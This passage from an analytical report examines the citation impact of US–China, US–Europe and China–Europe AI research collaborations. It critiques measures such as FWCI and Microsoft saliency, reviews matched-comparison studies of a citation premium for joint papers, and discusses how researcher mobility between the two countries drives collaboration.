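The simplest measure is the number of citations papers receive. For each region, Mishra and Wang add up the citations to all papers from a given year with at least one author there. They use full counting here too, so a US–China paper with 100 citations adds 100 to both the American and the Chinese total.

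Citations arrive slowly, so recent research looks weaker than older research. Mishra and Wang cite a 1965 estimate that papers take seven to ten years to receive due recognition. Their data date from August 2020, when papers from 2019 were about a year old. The delay hardly affects comparisons between pairings within a single year.

Paper age can badly distort citation averages over long periods if one pairing grew faster than another, because the faster-growing pairing's papers are newer on average. Suppose every paper receives three citations a year. If the average US–Europe paper is 12 years old and the average US–China paper is 7, the pairings average 36 and 21 citations per paper, a difference due entirely to age.

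Raw citation counts also favour fields with long reference lists, and researchers can manipulate the counts, for example by forming a citation cartel, in which they agree to cite one another.

Citations also depend on where the readers work. Wu and colleagues found that, across all of science, researchers in the United States and China both strongly prefer to cite work from their own country. Chinese researchers cite American work far more than American researchers cite Chinese work, and the Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work at all. A US–China paper is domestic in both countries, so it may gain citations from two large home audiences regardless of its quality.

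### Field-normalised scores

Analysts can correct for age and field by comparing each paper with similar ones. The best-known score of this kind is Field-Weighted Citation Impact (FWCI), which OpenAlex's *Attributes* defines as

FWCI = citations received ÷ citations expected for works of the same type, year and subfield.

A citation impact score of 1 is the world average. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* put the score of American AI publications about 50% above that of Chinese ones. But in its full ranking of countries, the United States was behind Georgia, Hong Kong, Switzerland and Singapore. Qatar, Palestine, Israel and Belarus came next, ahead of the countries of the European Union. Mishra, who co-wrote the report, and Wang call such results inexplicable.

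They blame the way the score combines papers. The AI Index averages the scores of each region's papers, and an average of ratios can differ greatly from a ratio of averages. Suppose a country has two papers. The first receives 6 citations in a subfield where 2 are normal, and the second receives 10 where 20 are normal. Their scores are 3.0 and 0.5, so the country's average is 1.75, well above the world average. But the country received 16 citations in total where 22 were normal, a ratio of 0.73.

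This objection is sound, but it doesn't explain why small countries in particular did so well. A more likely reason is that a single famous paper can lift a small country's average. If a country has 100 papers with a score of 1 and one paper with a score of 200, its average is almost 3. The same paper would raise the average of a country with 20,000 papers with a score of 1 by only 0.01. The three pairings have thousands of AI papers a year, so this problem affects them much less.

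Mishra and Wang add that their own results don't reproduce the odd ranking. That is a weak test, because their preferred measure adds up impact instead of averaging it, and a country with as few papers as Georgia could hardly have the highest total.

### Saliency

The preferred measure is saliency, which Microsoft estimated for every paper in Microsoft Academic Graph. It resembles PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A citation counts for more if it comes from an important paper, and that paper's importance depends in turn on the papers that cite it. A citation also counts for more if the citing paper mentions the work several times. Saliency is harder to manipulate than a simple citation count because citations from obscure papers add little.

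Saliency is also a forecast of a paper's importance five years ahead, made by an algorithm trained on past records. The algorithm gives citations about 92% of the weight, and a citation's value halves every 7.5 years. The remaining 8% or so goes to the paper's authors, institutions, venue and topic.

These other features matter more for a new paper because it has few citations. A little-known Chinese team could therefore gain saliency from a famous American partner before anyone has cited their paper. Mishra and Wang's figures for 2019 cover papers that were about a year old, so the figures may partly reflect the partners' reputations.

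To get the saliency of a region, Mishra and Wang add up the saliency of its papers. In simplified form,

S(F, W, t) = Σ s(p),

where s(p) is the saliency of paper p, and the sum covers all papers in field F from year t with an author in region W. The saliency ratio is one body of work's share of a larger total:

R = S(F, C, t) ÷ S(F, W, t),

where C is part of W. If W is all American AI papers and C is those with a Chinese co-author, R is the share of American impact that comes from US–China papers. Because saliency is a sum, a group of papers can reach a large share either by being important or by being numerous.

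### Total and average impact in AI

US–China AI papers have had more total citation impact than US–Europe ones since 2015. In 2019, US–China papers accounted for 17.5% of the impact of American AI research and 35.0% of the impact of Chinese AI research. US–Europe papers stayed at about 15% of American impact throughout the decade.

Dividing a share of impact by the matching share of papers turns these totals into averages:

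(joint saliency ÷ all saliency) ÷ (joint papers ÷ all papers) = saliency of the average joint paper ÷ saliency of the average paper.

A result of 1 means that joint papers are as important as the region's papers in general. The region's papers include the joint ones, so the last column compares the joint papers with the others alone:

| Joint papers | Share of the region's papers | Share of its impact | Relative to all its papers | Relative to its other papers |
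|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, for the United States (2019) | 16.3% | 17.5% | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| US–China, for China (2019) | 15.7% | 35.0% | 2.23 | 2.89 |
| US–Europe, for the United States (2010s) | about 10% | about 15% | about 1.5 | about 1.6 |

US–China papers led in total impact because there were more of them. They outnumbered US–Europe papers by about 63% but had only about 17% more total saliency, so the average US–Europe paper had about 40% more saliency than the average US–China paper.

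The US–Europe shares are rounded values for the whole decade, while the US–China shares are for 2019 alone. If the true US–Europe shares in 2019 were between 9% and 11% of papers and between 14% and 16% of impact, the ratio of impact share to paper share would be between 1.3 and 1.8, still above the US–China ratio of 1.07. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that US–Europe papers have the higher average impact, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

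The lead of US–China papers in total impact is less secure. It amounts to 2.5 percentage points of American impact, or one-seventh of the saliency of US–China papers. The misclassified papers from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and its four main Chinese partners made up perhaps 6% of US–China papers in 2019. If they had about two and a half times the average saliency, removing them would erase the lead.

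Whether the United Kingdom counts as part of Europe could matter even more. If Mishra and Wang excluded it, they missed US–UK papers amounting to as much as 6% of American output. Even if those papers had only half the citation impact of the average American paper, including them could raise the US–Europe share of impact by up to 3 points, enough to put that pairing ahead.

### Why China's ratio is twice the American one

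The same US–China papers score 1.07 for the United States and 2.23 for China because each country's score uses a different comparison group. In 2019, the average American AI paper had about twice the saliency of the average Chinese one, so a joint paper that was about average by American standards was well above average by Chinese standards. The two ratios do not show that China contributed less to these papers or gained more from them. They also do not show that having a foreign partner raises impact, since researchers with partners abroad may already be the most cited.

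Across all STEM fields, US–China papers made up 5.7% of China's output and 20.4% of its citation impact about a decade before 2019, a ratio of 3.6. By 2019 they made up 17.0% of output and 36.0% of impact, and the ratio had fallen to 2.1. Either the average impact of China's other papers had risen, or that of the joint papers had fallen as their number grew, or both.

Mishra and Wang also write that research with foreign partners accounts for most of the gains in China's AI impact, but their figures for 2019 don't establish this. China had very little impact in the 1980s, so nearly all of its 2019 total is a gain since then. Papers with an American co-author supplied 35% of that total. For foreign collaboration to account for half, papers with foreign but no American co-authors would have to supply at least another 15%.

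Evidence from outside AI supports a weaker version of the claim. *Research Impact Research Output and the Role of International Collaboration*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers all fields in the ten countries that published the most from 2010 to 2019. Without its international papers, China would lose much of its highly cited work, while its partners would lose more of their output than China would.

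### China–Europe papers

Mishra and Wang give no figures for the impact of China–Europe papers in AI. They report only that these papers' share of both regions' output and impact rose, and that it was much lower than the share of each region's papers with the United States. China–Europe papers therefore had less total impact than US–China or US–Europe papers, but their average impact per paper could have been higher or lower.

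Their results for medicine allow a comparison of averages:

| China's medical papers in 2019 | Share of output | Share of impact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the United States | 13.1% | 33.6% | 2.56 |
| With Europe | 5.4% | 13.6% | 2.52 |

The average China–Europe paper had almost as much citation impact as the average US–China paper. However, medicine is a poor guide to AI because China's role in the two fields was so different.

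The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from computer science. Gómez-Espés, Färber and Jatowt (2024), in *Benefits of international collaboration in computer science*, took journal articles from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex. Europe in their study is the EU27 with the United Kingdom, and China is the mainland. They kept only articles whose authors all worked at universities or companies, which excludes those with an author at a government research institute. Each article belongs to just one row below, and the last column multiplies the first two:

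| Where the authors worked | Articles | Average citations | Total citations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Europe | 84,701 | 38.12 | 3.23 |
| US and China | 73,420 | 27.89 | 2.05 |
| China and Europe | 26,267 | 24.14 | 0.63 |
| All three | 3,277 | 32.88 | 0.11 |
| US only | 835,456 | 37.24 | 31.11 |
| Europe only | 727,151 | 21.64 | 15.74 |
| China only | 692,924 | 13.32 | 9.23 |

China–Europe articles averaged the fewest citations of the three pairings, but 81% more than purely Chinese articles and 12% more than purely European ones. US–Europe articles received 37% more citations than US–China articles, close to the gap of about 40% in AI saliency.

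The agreement may be a coincidence, because these are raw citations and the China pairings are younger. US–China articles passed US–Europe articles in annual number only in 2014, and China–Europe articles also grew fastest in the last years of the data, so many of these articles had little time to collect citations. Gómez-Espés and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of Chinese work could explain some of its low citation rates. Age would also help explain why US–China articles are cited 25% less than purely American ones here, although the two are cited about equally in Mishra and Wang's single-year data.

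The totals also differ from Mishra and Wang's, with US–Europe articles far ahead. The citations span three decades, which favours US–Europe articles because that partnership is older. The collection also covers all of computer science and leaves out conference papers.

The pairings rank in the same order for articles by universities alone and for articles by universities and companies together. The order changes only for articles by companies alone, where China–Europe work has the highest average, though that average is based on 92 articles.

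### Joint papers compared with other international papers

The same three researchers later asked whether papers from the three large regions receive more citations than other international papers. Gómez-Espés, Färber and Jatowt (2025), in *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science*, used 3,171,282 computer science papers from 1990 to 2021, all with authors in more than one country. This time they counted Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as part of China, and again counted the United Kingdom as part of Europe. They sorted the papers into three groups:

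| Countries on the paper | Papers | Average citations | Median citations | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the US, China and Europe, and no others | 1,299,552 | 27.02 | 6 | 0.03% |
| At least one of the three, with other countries | 1,559,550 | 25.82 | 6 | 0.04% |
| Only other countries | 312,180 | 15.26 | 4 | 0.12% |

Papers written entirely within the three regions received only 5% more citations on average than papers that researchers in those regions wrote with outsiders, and the medians are equal. The third group received clearly fewer citations. The first group pools all three pairings, so the study can't show which pairing has the most impact.

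The averages in the first two groups are more than four times the medians because a few papers receive a very large share of the citations. The median paper in the third group has 4 citations instead of 6, a much smaller absolute difference than the one between the averages.

Individual countries show the same pattern. Canada's international papers averaged 35.52 citations with a partner from at least one of the three regions and 20.23 without. Japan's averaged 23.72 and 13.57. But wealth and education may explain part of the difference between the groups. Papers with at least one country classed as very highly developed on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which measures income, schooling and life expectancy, averaged 26.03 citations. Papers without one averaged 46% fewer.

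Gómez-Espés and colleagues also don't adjust citations for the age of the papers. Their statistical test of the differences between the three groups has degrees of freedom that match a sample of 1,559,550 papers, the size of the second group alone, so either the test or its description is wrong. With millions of papers, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so this error matters less than the lack of an age adjustment.

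The first group is also almost seven times as large as the set of joint articles in the 2024 study, although both cover the same years in the same database. The later study includes conference papers and uses a wider definition of China, which would explain some of the difference.

### Impact after Microsoft Academic Graph

Microsoft Academic Graph closed in 2021, so nobody can look up the saliency of a paper published today. Its licence let anyone who already had a copy keep using it (Microsoft Research, 2021). Anyone with a copy can therefore still reproduce the 2019 figures, but Mishra and Wang's series can't continue.

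OpenAlex provides citation counts, FWCI and percentile ranks for each paper, but not saliency. Microsoft published its method for calculating saliency in detail, so researchers could build a similar measure from OpenAlex data. They would need the full texts to count how often each paper mentions the works it cites, because OpenAlex only lists the cited works.

Someone with a 2020 copy of the Microsoft Academic Graph could also test the old forecasts, now that the five years after August 2020 have passed. OpenAlex stores the Microsoft Academic Graph IDs of the papers it inherited, so they could match the papers and see whether US–Europe work became more important on average.

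Newer evidence from field-normalised impact scores suggests that the order of the pairings may have changed. Clarivate reports that, across all fields, mainland China–EU27 papers now score higher on average than US–EU27 papers. The averages for all Chinese and all American papers have become similar, and US–China papers score above the American average.

In the 2010s, China's share of the world's AI saliency was well below its share of AI papers. Hung finds that in 2025 China had about 48% of high-impact AI papers and 38% of all AI papers among the 12 countries and blocs in the comparison. A joint paper now has to be much more influential than in 2019 to stand out from other Chinese research, so the ratio of 2.23 has probably fallen.

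## Whether US–China collaboration raises citations

US–China papers receive more citations than most Chinese AI papers, but perhaps only because their authors are better known or work in larger teams. A matched comparison partly addresses this problem by comparing joint papers only with papers that are similar in other ways. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) applied this method to AI papers in Microsoft Academic Graph and found that joint papers received more citations than comparable papers without the foreign partner.

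### How the papers are matched

AlShebli and colleagues assign each paper to the country where its last author works, because the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. A joint paper is US-led if its last author is at Stanford and a co-author is at Tsinghua, and China-led if the positions are reversed. They exclude a paper whose last author works in Germany, even if it has co-authors in both the United States and China. The rule also fails for papers with two leaders or alphabetical author lists.

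The citation premium comes from comparing US-led papers that have a Chinese co-author with US-led papers that don't, and China-led papers that have a US co-author with China-led papers that don't. The papers without a Chinese co-author include international ones, such as a US-led paper with a British co-author. For US-led papers, the premium is therefore the difference between having a Chinese partner and having any other partner or none.

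Joint papers have larger teams on average, and their number has grown over time. China-led joint papers are also more likely to have a last author at one of the 100 institutions with the most AI citations. Any of these differences could raise citations even if the foreign partner contributed nothing. The researchers therefore used coarsened exact matching, which sorts papers into groups with the same publication year, team size and last author's institution, and compares papers within each group. They counted the citations each paper received in its first two years.

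An invented example with two institutions shows how matching can shrink a gap:

| Last author's institution | Joint papers | Citations per joint paper | Other papers | Citations per other paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 5 | 80 | 4 |
| Both, before matching | 100 | 10.6 | 100 | 5.2 |
| Both, after matching | 100 | 10.6 | 100 | 8.8 |

Before matching, joint papers receive 104% more citations than other papers. But 80% of the joint papers come from the famous institution, compared with 20% of the others. Matching reweights the other papers to have the same mix, which raises their average to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 citations. The gap falls to 20%, so most of the original difference came from where the lead authors worked.

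### The premium by year

A preprint with the same title, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), gives yearly averages for 2005–2018. These are the matched results for selected years:

| Year | US-led, with China | US-led, without China | Difference | China-led, with the US | China-led, without the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.30 | 6.45 | −18% | 3.81 | 1.98 | +92% |
| 2010 | 5.29 | 5.62 | −6% | 4.30 | 2.12 | +103% |
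| 2014 | 7.99 | 6.79 | +18% | 6.66 | 3.67 | +81% |
| 2015 | 9.45 | 7.01 | +35% | 7.60 | 4.76 | +60% |
| 2016 | 12.32 | 7.78 | +58% | 7.73 | 5.09 | +52% |
| 2017 | 15.17 | 8.59 | +77% | 9.89 | 5.90 | +68% |
| 2018 | 16.27 | 10.36 | +57% | 11.37 | 7.86 | +45% |

China-led joint papers had a statistically significant citation premium over their matches in every year, ranging from 45% to 121%. US-led joint papers had no significant premium until 2015. The published version shows the same pattern, with a premium for China-led papers throughout and for US-led papers only in the last five years. AlShebli and colleagues write in the abstract that the two countries "have always been more impactful when collaborating", which is too strong for US-led papers. From 2005 to 2012, these averaged fewer citations than their matches, although the difference was never significant.

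The premium for China-led papers shrank as a percentage but grew in absolute terms, from 1.8 extra citations per paper in 2005 to 3.5 in 2018. The percentage fell because the average for China's other papers quadrupled.

The confidence intervals in the preprint's tables look too narrow, which makes the exact percentages less certain and the significance tests a more cautious guide. For US-led papers in 2005, the interval runs from −23% to −13%, which would mean a clear penalty for collaborating, but the significance test gives a p-value of 0.31.

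The tables also report an imbalance score, which is 0 if the two sets of papers have the same mix of years, team sizes and institutions, and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the invented example, the score is 0.6 before weighting and 0 afterwards. The preprint's yearly scores lie between 0.34 and 0.48. These are not a problem if they describe the papers before weighting, but if they describe the final comparison, some of the premium may still come from differences in institutions and team sizes.

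### A few extremely successful papers

For 2015–2018 combined, the preprint gives US-led joint papers an average of 13.7 citations, with a confidence interval from 11.4 to 16.0. An interval that wide for 13,755 papers implies a standard deviation of about 138 citations, compared with about 22 for China-led joint papers. A spread that large around an average of 14 is possible only if some papers received thousands of citations within two years.

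The US-led joint papers received about 70,000 more citations in total than they would have at their matches' average. Ten papers with 5,000 citations each would account for 50,000 of those and nearly all of the spread. The actual distribution may be less extreme, but a few papers could still account for much of the American premium.

AlShebli and colleagues also found that both countries were more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 1% when they worked together, so the premium isn't limited to a few extremely cited papers. This measure counts a paper with 10,000 citations the same as one that barely reaches the threshold, but it doesn't show whether collaboration raises citations for the typical paper.

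A second matched comparison is less sensitive to extreme cases. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used papers from 2000–2019 in DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They matched 3,229 US–China AI papers with purely Chinese and purely American papers that had the same publication year, journal or conference, and number of authors. They then compared citations using a rank-based test, in which the most cited paper counts only as one place above the next. The groups differed significantly after both two and five years. Min and colleagues conclude that joint papers are cited more than either country's separate work, but the test doesn't measure how much more.

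Matching on the journal or conference helps compare papers on similar topics, which AlShebli and colleagues' method doesn't do. But it may hide part of the benefit of collaboration if a foreign partner helps a team get into a better conference. Another weakness is that Min and colleagues don't match on institution. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement is useful, though both teams used Microsoft Academic Graph's labels to identify AI papers.

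Min and colleagues also give unmatched figures from Web of Science for 2017–2021, including a field-normalised impact score:

| AI papers | Number | Impact score | In the most-cited 1% | In the most-cited 10% | With at least one citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 28,428 | 2.7 | 6.1% | 28.5% | 83.5% |
| US without China | 67,988 | 2.5 | 4.9% | 23.7% | 73.6% |
| China without US | 107,112 | 1.6 | 3.3% | 17.0% | 72.7% |

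US–China papers lead on every measure, including the share with at least one citation, so the advantage extends to ordinary papers. But their impact score is only 8% higher than for American papers without Chinese co-authors. This is close to the 9% lead in Mishra and Wang's saliency data for 2019, and far below the 57–77% advantage in matched comparisons for 2017 and 2018.

This is odd, because matching normally makes a gap smaller. One reason is that AlShebli and colleagues' figure for US-led work leaves out China-led joint papers, which are cited less. Another may be that Web of Science omits many conference papers, probably including some very highly cited ones. It is fairly safe to say that US-led papers with Chinese partners have had a citation premium since about 2015, but its size is very uncertain.

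Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which Microsoft Academic Graph counts as American, may also contribute to the citation premium. The preprint's ranking of AI institutions, which Microsoft leads, treats the company as a single institution. When the Beijing laboratory leads a paper with a Chinese university, that paper is therefore probably compared with Microsoft papers from anywhere in the world. If the Beijing laboratory's papers receive more citations than Microsoft's other papers, they create a premium without any collaboration across the Pacific. Repeating the comparison without Microsoft would show how much this matters.

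### Better lead authors or better projects

Papers from the same university can have very different lead authors. For example, China-based researchers who had moved from the United States were more highly cited than their colleagues and far more likely to have American co-authors. Part of the citation advantage of US–China papers could therefore reflect the researchers' ability rather than the collaboration.

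AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author. Few authors had enough papers for an exact match, so the researchers allowed publication dates to differ by up to two years and treated all teams of five or more as the same size. The citation premium remained, especially in recent years, which is good evidence that better lead authors don't explain all of it. However, the looser matching controls less well for publication date and team size. For example, a joint paper with twelve authors can be matched with a paper with five.

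The same lead author may also save the best ideas for foreign partners. Working across a time difference of about twelve hours is inconvenient, so researchers might finish only the promising projects. In that case joint papers would receive more citations even if the foreign partner added nothing.

The preprint includes a test of this explanation using South Korea and Canada, which have a similar time difference. If inconvenience filtered out weak projects, their joint papers should also have a premium:

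| Papers from 2015–2018 | Matched joint papers | Average citations, joint papers | Average citations, matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada-led, with South Korea | 169 | 6.40 | 7.09 |
| South Korea-led, with Canada | 103 | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| US-led, with China | 13,755 | 13.69 | 8.61 |
| China-led, with the US | 10,638 | 9.52 | 6.16 |

The differences for South Korea and Canada are not statistically significant. The upper ends of the confidence intervals are about 30% above the matches' averages, so a premium as large as the 54–59% for the United States and China is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible with so few papers. US–China projects may also involve extra paperwork and political risk, which could filter out weak projects even if the time difference doesn't.

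The main text of the published version no longer contains this test, but it does report that China-led papers also receive more citations when they have South Korean co-authors. Beijing and Seoul are one hour apart, so a large time difference can't be necessary for the higher citation counts.

### Who cites the papers

Citations from compatriots could also explain the premium, and AlShebli and colleagues suggest that some researchers may cite compatriots deliberately to raise their country's standing. They repeated the analysis counting only citations from papers outside the United States for US-led papers, and only those from outside China for China-led papers. They first counted a paper as outside a country if its last author was, and then, more strictly, only if none of its authors were in that country. The pattern was broadly the same under both definitions.

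But this check removes only one of a joint paper's two home audiences, since citations from China to a US-led paper still count. Suppose a US-led paper would normally receive 10 citations, and a Chinese co-author brings 4 more from China:

| Citations from | Without a Chinese co-author | With a Chinese co-author |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 4 |
| China | 2 | 6 |
| Other countries | 4 | 4 |
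| Total | 10 | 14 |
| Total without the United States | 6 | 10 |

Excluding American citations raises the paper's citation premium from 40% to 67%, even though all the extra citations come from China. Counting only citations from countries other than the United States and China would be a better test.

A Chinese co-author could bring a paper to a large audience in China. Min and colleagues found that at least half of the citations to Chinese AI research came from China, whereas American AI research received more than half of its citations from abroad. They suggest that this may reflect the audience rather than the quality of the work. In their data, the citation premium for US-led joint papers appeared in 2015, around the time China's yearly output of AI papers passed that of the United States (2014 or 2015, depending on whether joint papers count). Chinese co-authors may have begun to bring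 in more citations because there were more Chinese readers to reach. But Chinese research was also improving in those years, which would have made Chinese co-authors better able to improve the work itself.

### Longer periods, other fields and conferences

AlShebli and colleagues compared citations two years after publication, which is a short time in which to judge a paper. They found a correlation of 0.85 between two-year and five-year citation counts. This doesn't rule out that joint papers attract attention sooner, so they also repeated the whole comparison with five-year counts, and the pattern held. Because their data end in 2021, this check includes only papers published by 2016 and covers only about the first two years of the premium for US-led papers.

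The citation premium depended little on which AI papers were included. The researchers added papers on computer vision, pattern recognition, machine learning and language processing, and found the premium both in the separate subfields and in the enlarged collection. It also remained when they counted a paper as a collaboration only if its first author worked in one country and its last author in the other. The first author has usually done most of the work, so the premium isn't limited to papers on which the foreign partner played a minor role.

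AlShebli and colleagues then ran the same comparison for seven other fields of computer science, including databases, computer security and programming languages. The citation premium was larger in AI than in any of them, so a general advantage of US–China computer science can't explain all of it. They take this to mean that collaboration matters more in AI. Alternatively, the most successful AI papers may attract far more citations than successful papers in other fields, which would make any advantage look bigger.

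The pattern may reverse across a wider range of fields. AlShebli and colleagues cite Kwiek, who studied six areas from engineering to the humanities and found that domestic collaborations had more impact than international ones for both the United States and China.

Citations may also be the wrong measure, because authors' reputations can attract them. AlShebli and colleagues looked at five large AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) that use double-blind review, in which reviewers judge papers without seeing names or affiliations. Joint papers were more likely than other papers to appear at each conference, whether the United States or China led the work, and the gap widened in recent years.

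This supports the idea that experts consider joint papers better, but it doesn't compare acceptance rates. The researchers divided the number of papers of each type at a conference by the total number of papers of that type, so the result also depends on how many teams submitted there. A Chinese team with an American partner may be more likely to submit to a leading international conference instead of a regional one. The percentages also don't appear to be matched for team size or institution.

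### What matching leaves open

Several differences between joint papers and their matches remain, and any of them could raise citations:

- **Number of institutions.** A joint paper normally has authors at two or more institutions, while a match with the same number of authors may come from a single laboratory. Comparing joint papers with collaborations between two institutions in the same country would separate the effect of a foreign partner from that of any outside partner.
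- **Topic.** Two AI papers from the same university may deal with a popular subject and an obscure one. US–China work isn't spread evenly across the field, as *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* shows. The separate results for subfields help, but popularity varies within subfields too.
- **Co-authors' ability.** Matching on the last author does nothing to equalise the rest of the team. A US-led paper with a leading Chinese researcher may be compared with one whose co-authors are all first-year students.
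- **Funding.** A joint team may have grants from both countries, which could pay for more staff or larger experiments.
- **Computing resources.** An American partner may give a Chinese team access to more powerful computers or models.

Computing resources may affect how often papers are cited. *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) covers scientific papers from 2012 to 2024 that used foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. Papers that used larger models generally received more citations, and by 2024 the models in American papers were on average 2.2 times as large as those in Chinese papers. American papers still had more impact when the models were of similar size, so computing resources can't explain the whole difference between the countries. Trišović and colleagues didn't examine joint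 papers separately, and the study covers science in general rather than AI research.

Some of these differences may result from the collaboration itself. If a Chinese team can run a larger experiment only because it has an American partner, the extra citations are a real benefit of working together, but not if the team would have had the same computers anyway. A study based on publication records can't distinguish these cases.

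Papers co-written by US and Chinese researchers tend to be cited more, and this association survives many checks. But the evidence doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how many citations an American or Chinese team would gain by adding a partner from the other country. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that science could benefit from more collaboration between the two countries. That is plausible, but even if collaboration raises citations for the projects researchers now choose, it might not do the same for additional projects, which could be less promising.

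### Other partner countries

AlShebli and colleagues also compared partners among the countries that publish the most AI research. US-led papers received more citations when they had co-authors in Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada, and the most when they had co-authors in China. China-led papers received more citations when they had co-authors in the United States, India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada or France. Among these partners, the United States ranked above only France.

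The researchers infer that the United States may have more to lose than China if the two stop collaborating, because it would lose its most successful partner while China would keep several partners more successful than the United States. They call the analysis exploratory. One weakness of the ranking is that the United States is China's most common partner, so their joint papers include many routine projects, whereas less common partnerships may exist mainly where researchers have an unusually good reason to work together.

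These results provide little evidence about Europe as a whole. The United Kingdom is the only European country on both lists, and France is only on China's. British authors are on nearly half of China–Europe papers, but the UK result is a poor guide to the rest, since British universities could have closer ties with China or attract different researchers. A paper with Chinese, British and American authors can also count for two partners, so some of the UK premium may come from papers that also have American authors.

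The ranking for US-led work can hold even though the average US–Europe paper has more citation impact than the average US–China paper. Those averages include papers led from either side, and China-led papers receive fewer citations than US-led ones. US–Europe papers may also come from more prominent institutions or larger teams, which would raise their average but not their premium over matched papers. Min and colleagues, who did not match papers, also found that American AI papers co-authored with China were more often among the most-cited 20% than those co-authored with other countries.

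A matched comparison of the three pairings would need to treat Europe as one region and use the same rules for each pairing. It would also need to separate papers by the region that leads them, because the US–China results differ so much between American-led and Chinese-led papers.

### Papers from the era of large language models

No matched comparison of US–China AI papers appears to cover the years since 2021. AlShebli and colleagues warn that large language models may have changed the field so much that their own results no longer apply.

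The comparison group has changed. Hung finds that China's average citations per AI paper have exceeded the American average since around 2019. In the preprint's matched data for 2018, US-led papers without China still received about 30% more citations than China-led papers without the United States, although the institutions in the two groups differ and Hung uses another database. If China-led papers without the United States have continued to improve, the percentage premium for China-led joint papers has probably kept falling. The premium for US-led joint papers could have risen if their Chinese audience grew, or fallen if restrictions discouraged the best researchers from collaborating.

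Hung cautions that citations depend partly on the size and habits of each country's research community, so China's higher average doesn't prove its research is better. This caution also applies to any new estimate of the premium, so citations from third countries matter more than they did in 2018.

Papers from 2022 and 2023 have now had two full years to collect citations, so researchers could repeat the original comparison on them. The main obstacle is that OpenAlex is missing some affiliations, and a joint paper with no Chinese affiliation listed would fall into the comparison group. If joint papers receive more citations, these errors would raise the comparison group's average and make the citation premium look smaller than it is.

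## What creates joint papers and what prevents them

Researchers who have worked in both the United States and China write far more US–China papers than their colleagues do. AlShebli and colleagues, who measured the citation premium, also followed AI scientists who had published from one country and then began publishing from the other. They matched these movers with scientists of similar career length, output and citations who had not made the move, and compared how often the two groups had co-authors in the other country:

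| Where the scientists work now | Movers' papers with co-authors in the other country | Matched colleagues' papers |
|---|---|---|
| China (movers came from the US) | 54.45% | 2.78% |
| United States (movers came from China) | 42.21% | 1.46% |

The movers' rate was about 20 times their colleagues' rate in China and 29 times in the United States, so a small number of movers can account for many joint papers. If every scientist wrote the same number of papers and the matched colleagues were typical, scientists who came from the United States would need to make up only about 5% of China's AI scientists to write half of the country's papers with American co-authors. In the United States, the equivalent share would be about 3%. Movers may matter even more, because a scientist who never left China may have an American co-author only through a returnee in the same laboratory.

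Part of the gap must come from differences between scientists who move and those who don't. A scientist with friends and former classmates in Beijing is more likely to take a job there and would probably have written some joint papers anyway. Matching on career length and citations doesn't remove this difference.

Scientists who move between the United States and China often still write papers with people in the country they left a decade later. Those who moved to China had American co-authors on 57% of their papers immediately after the move and on about 36% ten years later. For those who moved to the United States, the share of papers with Chinese co-authors rose from 45% to 51% over the same interval. The early figures probably include projects that began before the move. The ten-year figures cover only people who moved by about 2011, because the data end in 2021. The rise among scientists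 who moved to the United States may also have occurred because China had many more AI researchers to work with by the end of the period.

### Who moves

Nearly all the researchers who moved had Asian ancestry (98.8% of those going to the United States and 96.0% of those going to China), according to software that estimates ancestry from names. The software does not identify nationality, but most of these researchers presumably have family or educational links with China. Policies that make life harder for scientists of Chinese descent therefore affect the people most likely to write joint papers.

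Scientists who moved to China had longer careers, more papers and more citations than those who moved to the United States. Similar proportions of the two groups, 27% and 29%, came from one of the 100 leading institutions, but 37% of those who moved to the United States found a post at one, compared with 20% of those who moved to China.

AlShebli and colleagues counted only people who had published before they moved, which leaves out many doctoral students. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites a 2024 study by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38% of researchers at leading American AI institutions had studied at Chinese universities and 37% in the United States.

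The number of Chinese students in the United States, in all subjects, fell 29%, from 372,532 in 2019–20 to 265,919 in 2024–25, according to figures quoted in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026). The number of American students in China fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to under 2,000, most of them undergraduates on short courses.

Established Chinese AI researchers have been slower to leave the United States. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. This sample does not measure how many new researchers arrived.

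Chen writes that a massive outflow of US-trained Chinese scientists after 2018 severed many scientific ties. The effect on joint papers is probably more gradual. In AlShebli and colleagues' averages, scientists who return to China at first write at least as large a share of their papers with US coauthors as those who stay in America write with Chinese coauthors. Ten years later, the share is 36% for returnees and 51% for those who stayed, so returnees write about 30% fewer joint papers for the same total output. Most of these scientists moved before relations worsened, however, and someone who left because of an investigation might well avoid American partners altogether.

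There is less evidence on movement between China and Europe. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, whose working paper Fortune (2024) summarised, studied how tension between the United States and China affected scientists' careers and found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019, and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. Some of the joint papers the United States loses this way may therefore be written between China and the United Kingdom instead.

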